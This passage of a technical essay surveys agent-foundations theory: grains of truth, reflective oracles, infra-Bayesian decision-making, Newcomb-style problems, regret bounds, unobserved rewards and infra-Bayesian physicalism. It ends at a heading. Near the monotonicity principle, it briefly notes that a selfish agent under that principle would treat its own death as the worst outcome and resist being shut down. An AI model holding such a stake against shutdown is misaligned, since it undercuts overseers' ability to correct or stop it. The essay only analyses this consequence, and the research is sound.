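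The true environment is harder to include in the prior when it contains other agents. Gelb imagines an agent called Omega that can predict Bob perfectly. Bob cannot predict Omega equally well, because his model of Omega would have to include a complete model of himself. If he had one, he could look up what it predicts he will do next and do something else. Even AIXI has this problem, because its hypotheses are all programs and no program can compute AIXI, so none of them describes a world that contains a second AIXI.

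A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that one can learn a rule without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns the size of either its largest group of mutually connected points or its largest group of mutually unconnected points. Both sizes are very hard to compute for large networks, but one query is enough to learn which one the function returns. If the query is a network of 50 points that are all connected to each other, the first size is 50 and the second is 1. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived. It is very unlikely that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

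A prior that leaves out the true environment is sometimes harmless. In an example of Gelb's, an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this probability converges to ½, and no fixed bias would predict the tosses better. But if the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, the probability never converges. It is exactly ⅔ after every run of heads, when a run of tails twice as long is about to begin.

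An agent that chooses actions can do far worse, as the mathematician David Matolcsi shows in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Suppose one action is always right and the other always wrong, and the agent's hypotheses are all bandits. Its policy takes the wrong action as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and takes the right one forever after the first break in the pattern. The pattern lasts not much more than two steps on average in any bandit, so with γ = 0.99 the regret is at most about 0.02 in every bandit, and it tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The policy therefore learns the class, but it takes the wrong action forever in an environment where the observations always alternate.

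A Bayes-optimal agent that knows its actions cannot affect its observations avoids this mistake, under mild conditions on its prior. An agent that is less sure can still go wrong. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent keeps taking an action that lowers its reward until a certain step, a long reward will follow. The agent complies, no reward comes, and a new message promises a bigger reward at a later step. Under some priors, such messages are at all likely only on hypotheses where the latest promise is true, so the agent complies again. The class of hypotheses is learnable and contains no traps, but it does not contain an environment where every promise is false. The agent wastes a fixed share of its effective lifetime, however close γ is to 1.

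### Priors that contain the other agents

One response is to enlarge the prior to include the other agents. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies the others follow. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all players of an infinitely repeated game are Bayes-optimal and their priors have a grain of truth, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching policies.

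It is hard to find a class of policies that contains the best responses to its own members. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. For each step t, the class contains the policy that cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the policy that defects only after the opponent does. A Bayes-optimal player facing such an opponent cooperates until a defection seems likely soon and then defects first, which is also a policy in the class. If the class is extended with tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, it no longer contains the Bayes-optimal policy. Until 2016, the only known classes with a grain of truth were toy examples.

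Leike and colleagues construct a large one with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", even if T itself consults the oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the less likely one according to the answer. If the oracle always answered "1", the program would always output 0, and the other way round. Instead, the oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, where both answers are allowed.

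An agent with access to such an oracle can find a Bayes-optimal action against opponents that use the same oracle, so its own policy belongs to the class of policies it has beliefs about. The class also contains every computable policy. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but some are limit computable, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, though the program never outputs how close its current guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to a limit-computable class that works for any computable game.

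A grain of truth does not guarantee convergence to equilibrium if the agents must also learn the rules of the game, because a Bayes-optimal agent that expects traps may never explore enough to correct its prior. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using posterior sampling converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two such agents need not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, since always defecting is also an equilibrium. It also describes the solution as purely theoretical.

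*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to model agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent's own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that expects its opponent to make the same choice with probability p values cooperation at 3p and defection at p + 4(1 − p), so it cooperates if p is above ⅔. A Solomonoff prior favors such beliefs, because a universe whose agents share a program has a shorter description than one whose agents don't. The paper proves that these agents converge to equilibria in which each policy is nearly a best response to the agent's own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions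 correlate with others' actions.

All of these agents still need the true environment in their prior, and they include it by using hypotheses that no computer can evaluate exactly.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism drops the requirement that the true environment be in the prior. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An agent too small to model the whole world may still learn some of its regularities, such as "every other bit is 0", and should be able to use them without a theory of the other bits. Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the tools come from imprecise probability theory, which had been used mostly by decision theorists and economists.

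In its simplest form, the theory works as follows.

1. The agent represents a belief by a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. For example, the set may contain every distribution that gives heaven a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent knows nothing about some event, the set allows every probability for it.
2. A hypothesis, or law, Λ assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over infinite histories. One can build a law from a set of environments by combining π with each of them and adding all mixtures and limits of the resulting distributions. An ordinary environment is a law whose credal sets each have one member. (A semimeasure whose missing probability stands for ignorance also defines a law.)
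3. The value of a policy under a law is its worst-case expected utility: V(π, Λ) = the lowest expected value of u under any distribution in Λ(π).
4. The agent has a prior w over laws and picks the policy with the highest sum of w(Λ) · V(π, Λ) over all Λ.

People often picture the worst case as an adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and does as much harm as the law permits. If the true environment obeys the law, it can't do more harm than Murphy would, so the agent gets at least V(π, Λ), even if the environment is far too complex for the agent to model.

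The regret of π under Λ is the highest value any policy has under Λ, minus V(π, Λ). With this definition, learnability and the theorem about Bayes-optimal policies carry over with the same proofs. Traps also carry over, since the heaven-and-hell environments L and R are themselves laws.

Matolcsi describes a simple learnable case, in which each action has its own credal set of observations. The ordinary bandit strategy of favouring the action with the best average so far works here too. Murphy may make a bad action look good by giving it high rewards at first, but the agent switches once that action's average falls below what another action guarantees. Kosoy has also proved learnability for laws with finitely many states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does.

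### A bet that a Bayesian loses

Gelb gives an example in which the worst-case rule protects an agent but a misspecified prior does not. Omega knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega asks one of the questions, and the agent may bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega can predict how the agent will bet.

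Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with whether he is right. He expects to gain ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = $0.05 per round, so he bets. But Omega picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, which has probability ¼, so his true expectation is

¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −$0.475.

Over 100 rounds he should expect to lose $47.50.

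Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every distribution that makes the four combinations of answers equally likely, no matter how Omega chooses the question. If she plans to answer both questions, her worst case is the distribution Bob actually faces, under which the plan is worth −$0.475. If she plans to bet only on the first question, her worst case is that Omega asks it exactly when she would be wrong, which makes the plan worth −$0.50. Declining is worth $0 in every case, so she declines.

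Bob's mistake is leaving the hypothesis "I lose three bets in four, whatever I answer" out of his prior. A Bayesian who included it could learn to stop betting. Gelb argues that Bob must either accept such losses or give up the assumption that his bets do not influence the answers, which would mean believing in an odd causal structure. Ingrid does not have to model Omega, but if Omega chose its questions at random, her caution would make her forgo $0.05 per round.

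### Updating without abandoning the plan

An expected-utility maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule has no reason to abandon an optimal plan. An agent with a credal set may have reason to abandon its plan if it uses the obvious update rule, which conditions each distribution in the set separately.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* illustrates this with two environments. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to the two.

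| Says after heads | Says after tails | Expected utility in Copy | Expected utility in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best of these plans is to say "tails" every time. (The theory uses deterministic policies here, because it does not assume a source of randomness that the environment cannot read. With one, the agent could reach 0.625.)

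If the coin lands heads, saying "heads" yields 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" yields 0 and 1. An agent that conditions each environment separately on this result finds that both answers have a worst case of 0, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If saying "heads" after heads yielded 0.1 in Reverse Heads instead of 0, the agent would strictly prefer to say "heads". Yet before the flip, the plan of always saying "tails" would still have a worst case of 0.5, against 0.3 for naming the side that came up.

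The remedy is to remember, for each environment, the utility that the agent would have received if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that would have said "tails" after tails carries forward ½ × 1 = 0.5 for Copy and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 for Reverse Heads. It adds to these the utility of its answer, multiplied by ½, the probability of heads:

- Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so the worst case is 0.25.
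- Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so the worst case is 0.5.

These are the numbers from the original plan, so the agent sticks to it.

In general, each element of the agent's belief is a pair (m, b), where m is a distribution multiplied by a scale factor and b is a number. A policy's value under the pair is its expected utility under m, plus b. After an observation, the agent restricts m to the histories that agree with it, and adds to b the expected utility from the histories it rules out. The agent then rescales all the pairs together, so that constant utilities of 0 and 1 have worst-case values of 0 and 1. In the example, rescaling turns 0.25 and 0.5 into 0 and 0.5, which leaves their order unchanged.

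If there is only one pair, b adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. With several pairs, the updated belief depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in histories that did not occur, which a Bayesian can ignore. For example, if the agent would have said "heads" after tails, the amounts to carry forward are 0 and 0.25, and the better answer after heads is "heads", as the last two rows of the table show.

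### Environments that respond to the policy

An ordinary environment responds to the agent's actions, but not to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Newcomb's problem is not an environment of this kind. In one version, the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

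A simple worst-case rule treats "full" and "empty" as two possible environments. The worst case is then $0 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so the agent takes both. But if the predictor is perfect, two of the four combinations cannot happen. Kosoy and Appel exclude them with what they call the Nirvana trick. Each prediction has its own environment, where an agent that acts against the prediction gets an infinite reward. Murphy never chooses an environment where that would happen, so taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1.

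Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) describes a later version in which the probability of a contradictory history disappears. Murphy then has nothing to gain from such a history, so infinite rewards are unnecessary.

The method can fail if a prediction concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do this should get $10. But Murphy can choose the environment where the predictor expects the agent to take both. The second box is then empty, so the agent never gets to refute the prediction and receives at most $1. The good policy has the same worst case as a bad one, so the agent has no reason to prefer it.

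Gelb's condition for avoiding this is pseudocausality, which requires that no suboptimal policy differ from an optimal one only in situations that have probability 0 under the suboptimal policy. If the condition holds and the agent faces the problem repeatedly, policies that are optimal under the law as γ tends to 1 are also optimal for the original problem. A little noise restores the condition. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the probability that a false prediction goes unrefuted for 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007.

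One critic of the Nirvana trick objected that it only returns the answer its users put in, since they rule out the unwanted cases by hand. Kosoy answered that the interesting question is what a learning agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learners fail to converge to the best reward in some repeated games of this kind, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner converges if the game is pseudocausal. Kosoy is inclined not to expect success in the other games, because an agent that sees something impossible under a hypothesis must discard that hypothesis to be able to learn. The critic expects more of a learning agent, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

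### Regret bounds and a first implementation

Learnability only guarantees that regret eventually vanishes, so later work studies how fast it does. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) considers slot machines that each have a fixed but unknown credal set of outcome distributions. In every round, the agent picks a machine and an adversary picks a distribution from that machine's set. Regret is the most total reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the sets, minus the total reward it received.

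Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and acts on the most optimistic one. For hypotheses that restrict the outcomes through linear equations, its regret after T rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(WT).

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values. The other two numbers describe the geometry, with s being the sine of an angle between a credal set and the boundary of the set of all distributions, and R measuring how sensitive the problem is to small errors. The numbers of machines and outcomes do not appear. Growth with √T is the best possible in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and no algorithm does better on them.

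*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) reduces Z² to Z and extends the theory to many other problems. It generalises the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much an agent may have to lose when several hypotheses fit its current predictions almost equally well. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the fit gets closer, and the agent can estimate the environment well enough, regret grows more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves regret that grows like T raised to a power below 1.

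The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits whenever the market's odds violate it. The total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can keep winning, and the odds must eventually satisfy every true hypothesis. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the agent's reward.

Their second application is to problems with S states and A actions, in which an adversary chooses each transition from a credal set. Over T episodes of H steps, regret is at most about H · √(S³AT). The best earlier bound was about H² · (SAT²)^(1/3), partly because it allowed for larger total rewards. If the number of episodes grows by a factor of 1,000, the new bound grows by a factor of about 32 and the old one by a factor of 100. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient.

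*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working implementation, for problems that have no states and finitely many outcomes. The agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when its belief contains only one pair (m, b). In the version of Newcomb's problem above, with a predictor of accuracy α, taking one box is worth 10α and taking both is worth 1 + 10(1 − α). The agent chooses optimally, taking one box when α is above 0.55 and both when it is below.

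Aryal and colleagues also test the infra-Bayesian agent on two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better machine sometimes costs 1,000 instead. The Bayesian agents start with a prior probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not use such a probability.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
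|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with a good prior in risky worlds, but its median regret in mostly safe worlds is about a hundred times higher. The Bayesian that fails has the true environment among its hypotheses but gives it too little weight, so the experiment tests a bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis. The agent's regret also grows in proportion to time, unlike the theoretical bounds.

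### How strong the guarantees are

Matolcsi considers the general guarantees "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. A policy can have low regret under every law in the agent's class and still be foolish. Suppose the agent loses 1 for each step in hell and 0.1 for each wrong action, and consider again the policy that takes the wrong action as long as the observations alternate. If a law lets Murphy choose the observations freely, the agent loses 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 per step when Murphy alternates between heaven and hell, and 1 per step in constant hell. Murphy therefore chooses constant hell, which breaks the pattern, so the flaw adds almost nothing to the policy's regret. In a real environment that alternates, the policy would still take the wrong action forever.

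A richer class of laws helps, even if the laws are not exact. Suppose hell appears at exactly the steps whose numbers are square-free, meaning not divisible by any square larger than 1. About 60.8 per cent of numbers are square-free. A simple law can capture most of this pattern by forbidding hell at multiples of 4 and 9, which lets Murphy put hell at 66.7 per cent of the steps. If a policy takes the wrong action whenever it sees the square-free pattern, Murphy can cause a loss of 0.608 + 0.1 = 0.708 by producing that pattern, which is more than the 0.667 from putting hell at every permitted step. The policy therefore has a regret of at least 0.04 under this law, so an agent that learns the law cannot have this flaw. Matolcsi sees this as the main hope of the approach, but doubts that anyone can say which laws would be detailed enough for the real world and still fit inside an agent.

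He illustrates the worry with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. No law it knows explains this luck. Murphy would not have allowed the luck merely to lure the agent to the stove, since it is worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand. The guarantee no longer covers the situation, so it does not prevent the agent from touching the stove.

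Kosoy replied that a natural algorithm picks a plausible hypothesis and follows its best policy, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it. Such exploration can look stupid and still turn out to be useful, as it did for early chemists. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring the stove, and that good weather is a strange reason to lose the guarantee. Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out the behaviour, but the first candidate made no sense, because two laws can be true at once without sharing an optimal policy. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove from time to time.

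One proposed repair is to add laws that limit the average loss from events unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi asks over what period the average is taken. If it is a fixed number of steps, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck eventually violates every such law. If it is the agent's whole lifetime, the law has to depend on γ, and the class may stop being learnable. For example, a law might be that the stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, and the agent could test this only by getting burnt for that long.

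A more common objection is that worst-case choice is too pessimistic, since almost any action could end in disaster. Kosoy answers that the agent assumes the worst only within each law and weighs the laws by a prior. Suppose one law has weight 0.01 and permits anything, and another has weight 0.99 and limits the risk of a stroke in the next hour to one in a million. If utility depends only on observations and its minimum is 0, every policy is worth 0 under the first law. That law therefore does not affect the choice, and the agent plans for a world in which strokes are rare.

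Appel and Kosoy add that low regret also helps in favorable environments. If two laws are true of the same environment, and one guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and the other 0.6, an agent with low regret under both gets close to 0.6 or more. But this guarantee doesn't cover favorable features of the environment that none of the agent's laws describes. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable, and cites the success of simple deep learning algorithms across many domains as evidence. Nobody has yet written down such a prior for infra-Bayesian agents.

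## Caring about things that are never observed

An infra-Bayesian agent does not need a full model of the world, but its utility function still depends only on its own actions and observations. Many goals do not fit this form. In an example from Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result. If her observations are the same whether that person lives or dies, a utility function over histories must give both outcomes the same value.

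Hibbard argued for such functions on the grounds that a history contains all the information an agent has about an outcome. That is true of Alice, but she cares about the person, not her information about them. Designers may also want an agent to pursue something it can check only occasionally, such as a person's judgement of its work, because each question takes up that person's time.

### Replacing the unobserved value with an estimate

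The usual repair is to value each history by what it implies about the unobserved facts. Let x be a full description of the world, U(x) its utility, and h the agent's infinite history. Given a joint prior over x and h, define

u′(h) = E[U(x) | h],

the expected value of U for an agent that has seen h.

Suppose Alice's donation buys mosquito nets that arrive with probability 0.8 and then prevent 10 cases of malaria. If the nets arrive, she gets a thank-you card half of the time. If they don't, she never gets one. A history with a card has u′ = 10. Without a card, the probability that the nets arrived is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = ⅔, so u′ is about 6.67. She gets a card with probability 0.4, so the average of u′ is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6.67 = 8, which equals the expected number of cases prevented, 0.8 × 10. The two averages agree for every policy, so the repair does not change which policy is Bayes-optimal.

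It does change regret. Kosoy's example has two actions, a and b, and only one possible observation, so the agent never learns anything. Under one hypothesis, a always leads to a state with reward 1 and b to a state with reward 0. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. Nothing is irreversible, so there are no traps. If the hypothesis that favours a has a prior weight of 0.6, the agent's best policy is always to choose a.

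| | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of always choosing a | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility of an agent told the true hypothesis | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bayesian regret of always choosing a | 0.4 | 0 |

After the repair, a is worth 0.6 and b is worth 0.4 at every step, under both hypotheses. Even an agent that knew the true environment would have to use these averages, so it would also choose a. Regret measured this way is therefore 0, as if there were nothing to learn, although the agent has a 40 per cent chance of earning nothing forever. The true regret stays at 0.4 however close γ is to 1.

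*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives this as one of three objections to the repair. Another is that learning theory requires assumptions about the utility function, and an assumption natural for U may make little sense for u′. For example, a simple count of malaria cases can become a very complicated function of what Alice reads and hears. The remaining one is that different agents have different observations, and no natural joint prior covers them all. If each agent's utility is a function of its own observations, there is no obvious way to state that two agents want the same thing.

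### Rewards that an experiment can measure

The agent in Kosoy's example cannot learn because the two states differ only in reward. Kosoy compares this to Alice valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world would behave the same without it. Caring about people in Africa is different because someone could go and check on them.

Kosoy therefore defines reward as a function of instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies the probability of each way the world could respond to anything the agent might do from now on. Two situations that no experiment could tell apart are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. An instrumental reward function must also be continuous and affine. Affine means that the reward of a mixture of two states is the average of their rewards, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture.

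Suppose, for example, that the agent has one step left, two actions, and two possible observations, 0 and 1. The instrumental state is then a pair (p, q), where p is the probability of observing 1 after one action and q is the probability after the other. The reward (p + q)/2 is affine, and the agent can estimate it by tossing a coin to choose an action and recording what it observes. The reward p × q is not affine, because a fair coin toss between the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an average reward of 0, while the state (½, ½) has a reward of ¼. The agent can't distinguish that coin toss from the state (½, ½), because it can try only one action.

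Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function, there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. Conversely, every such experiment with a bounded score for each result defines an instrumental reward function.

An experiment can damage what the agent cares about. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximiser that pulls levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows the metal but also makes the machinery thrash and ruin it. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to learn which levers work, but it has to keep the box closed most of the time if it wants paperclips to exist.

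An experiment of this sort makes the two-action example learnable. The experiment is a third action, an audit, which earns nothing but shows whether the previous action earned 1 or 0. An agent that chooses a, audits, and then takes the right action forever loses at most the reward from its first two steps. Its regret is therefore at most 1 − γ², which is 0.19 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.002 for γ = 0.999.

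Kosoy's regret bound covers problems in which the agent can observe the current state but does not know what it means. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but it has to weigh some to find out whether gold is heavier. If there are no traps and the experiments have a bounded expected length, some family of policies has a Bayesian regret that tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The main term of the bound depends on how long the experiments take, how much the starting state can matter, and how rich the class of possible reward functions is. Another term, which vanishes faster, depends on the class of possible dynamics. Kosoy warns that this term may still matter in practice, since a realistic model can have exponentially many states.

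The reward may also depend on the history so far, in which case Kosoy calls the reward function semi-instrumental. This is more flexible, perhaps too flexible. For any policy, there is a semi-instrumental reward function that makes that policy Bayes-optimal under any prior, so without further assumptions, being optimal for such a function is not evidence of intelligence.

Instrumental rewards handle the agent's own death badly. A bodyguard robot, for example, might be able to save its client only by stepping in front of a bullet. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, whatever happens to the client, its death is a single instrumental state with a single reward, so it cannot prefer a death that saves the client to one that does not. Giving up on learnability would allow different rewards for different deaths. Kosoy prefers to add an advisor who knows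 the dangers, as in delegative reinforcement learning, and thinks learnability could plausibly be proved in that setting.

### Rewards over a chosen description

Few people would know how to write "fewer people have malaria" as a function of instrumental states. Kosoy's later proposal, hidden rewards, starts with a description of the world in whatever terms suit the goal. This description, or ontology, consists of a set of states, the observation that each state produces, and rules for how states change. The rules use credal sets, so they can leave much about these changes unspecified. Reward is a function of these states and the agent's actions.

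A hypothesis then adds detail with its own, usually much larger, set of states and a map that translates each of them into a state of the original ontology. An ontology for Alice's goal might record only who is ill, while a hypothesis might describe mosquitoes, parasites and blood cells. She can use the map to work out how many people are ill in each detailed state, so she can plan with the hypothesis.

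But an ontology can conflict with the evidence. Suppose it has two states, healthy and ill, illness is permanent, and a test strip is blue for healthy and red for ill. No hypothesis that fits this ontology allows red followed by blue. Kosoy sees no reason why the world should agree with an ontology that reflects only what the agent happens to value, and so looks for undogmatic ontologies, which can accommodate every possible pattern of observations.

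This demand is easy to satisfy in useless ways. If we let people recover, every sequence of colours becomes possible, but reward is then just a function of the colour. If we also cut the link between colour and health, the reward is hidden again, but the agent can't learn about it. An ontology that uses the instrumental states themselves, with complete uncertainty about which one the agent starts in, avoids both problems. Kosoy has since found a way to construct many others, including some with finitely many states. There is still no general account of which hidden rewards are also semi-instrumental, and so probably learnable.

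### When the agent's best description changes

An agent's goals may refer to things that its best theory of the world does not include. A paperclip maximiser might find that a theory of quantum fields predicts its observations better than any theory of solid objects. It would then need to know which arrangements of fields are paperclips. Peter de Blanc studied this problem in 2011 under the name "ontological crises".

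Demski argues for giving up utility functions over complete descriptions of the world. If utility were a function of the microscopic facts, an agent would have to know microscopic physics before it could want anything. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which assigns values to propositions, an agent can value "my neighbour is well" without knowing what neighbours are made of. When it learns about atoms, it adds propositions about atoms and adjusts its values so that they are consistent with one another.

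Kosoy agrees the problem is real but thinks the framework only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their values, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy also considers the framework unnecessary because utility can be a function of macroscopic states, and microscopic physics can be treated as a more detailed hypothesis about how those states change.

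Demski worried that such an agent would be completely uncertain about everything microscopic, and so fear that any unusual experiment might destroy the world. Kosoy answered that the agent's prior is spread over detailed hypotheses, each of which removes much of that uncertainty, and Demski accepted this. They still disagree about whether human values fit any single ontology. Demski imagines someone who sees the world partly as a classical economist and partly as a hippie. Reconciling the two views takes philosophical work that may never end, so there may never be a fixed set of things for a utility function to be about. Kosoy would attribute this to people's preferences being only partly coherent and changing over time, and would have an AI learn how those preferences change.

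Kosoy's reply answers the argument from physics well, since an agent clearly can care about people before it knows about atoms. The reply is less convincing about values that are still developing, because it places them outside the theory of rational agents without explaining what an agent with such values should do.

### Valuing computations

Translating physics into the terms of a goal also creates a problem. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel point out that once a hypothesis includes such a translation, adding "if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles" takes very little extra description. A prior that favours short descriptions would give this absurd rule considerable weight. Translating physics into observations creates the same problem. An agent that describes the world through its camera can easily suspect that the laws of physics change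 when someone covers the lens.

They solve this by making utility depend on which computations the universe runs and what those computations output. Each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms, but it must also include a relation between the physical facts and the outputs of programs. A paperclip maximiser of this kind wants the universe to run computations that simulate a world full of paperclips. Kosoy acknowledges in the AXRP interview that such an agent cannot prefer a real paperclip to a simulated one. But because utility functions for all agents have the same inputs, it is possible to define when two agents want the same thing.

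Kosoy and Appel use an operation called the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would be different had the program produced a different output. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 (lit) + 0.1 (unlit) = 0.3, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7. The agent must start with a credal set that leaves the output open, because with ordinary probabilities the transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

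### Why more computation always had to be better

The figure of 0.7 is only a lower bound. Any physical theory could be refined into a more detailed one that might reveal more running programs, so the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore gains nothing by disliking a program, because in the worst case the program is running anyway. This leads to the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse.

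In an example of Kosoy's, an agent cares only about being in a red room, which it likes, and being in a green room, which it hates. Its effective utility in each situation is the lowest utility among that situation and any other in which more computations are running.

| Experiences that the universe runs | Intended utility | Effective utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 0 | −10 |
| Red only | 10 | 0 |
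| Green only | −10 | −10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The agent wanted to avoid green rooms, but it now gains nothing by avoiding them if it also experiences the red one. It also ranks never existing as low as seeing only green. More generally, the destruction of everything the agent cares about is always the worst outcome, and creating another, unconnected world can't be bad on balance. A selfish agent considers its own death the worst outcome and never objects to extra copies of itself, which would make it hard to persuade such an agent to shut down. The principle also conflicts with ordinary concern about malaria, because an agent could want healthy people to exist but could not consider the existence of someone in agony bad in itself.

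Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since people can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggested four explanations, in order of plausibility. First, humans may not be perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary need for them to be. Second, the formalism may be wrong. Third, an agent can never be sure that death is the end, so what looks like a preference for dying may be a belief in some kind of afterlife. Fourth, the principle may be correct, in which case people should accept it.

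Marcus Ogren presents a repair, with mathematics by Kosoy, in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). The new bridge transform starts from the possibilities the old one allows and keeps only those in which the physical world reveals as little as possible about computations. An agent using it can therefore conclude that a program is not running, and can prefer that it doesn't run.

A drawback of the new transform is that learning more can add possibilities instead of only removing them. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs and one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the transform implies that the program is not running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, which was previously ruled out. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere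 with learning for this reason. Nobody has yet shown whether it does, because regret has not been defined for physicalist agents. Ogren calls the missing learning theory the biggest hole in the framework.

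## Computing the best policy

The proof that a continuous utility function has a best policy picks a convergent subsequence out of infinitely many policies, but it doesn't show how to compute the best policy's actions. There may be no program that outputs them. A program might still approach them by revising its answers forever, which is called computing them in the limit. Even a program that finds the actions may take too long for an agent that has to act. AIXI is uncomputable, and a close approximation to it is computable in the limit, but neither is anywhere near practical.

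### Why no program computes AIXI

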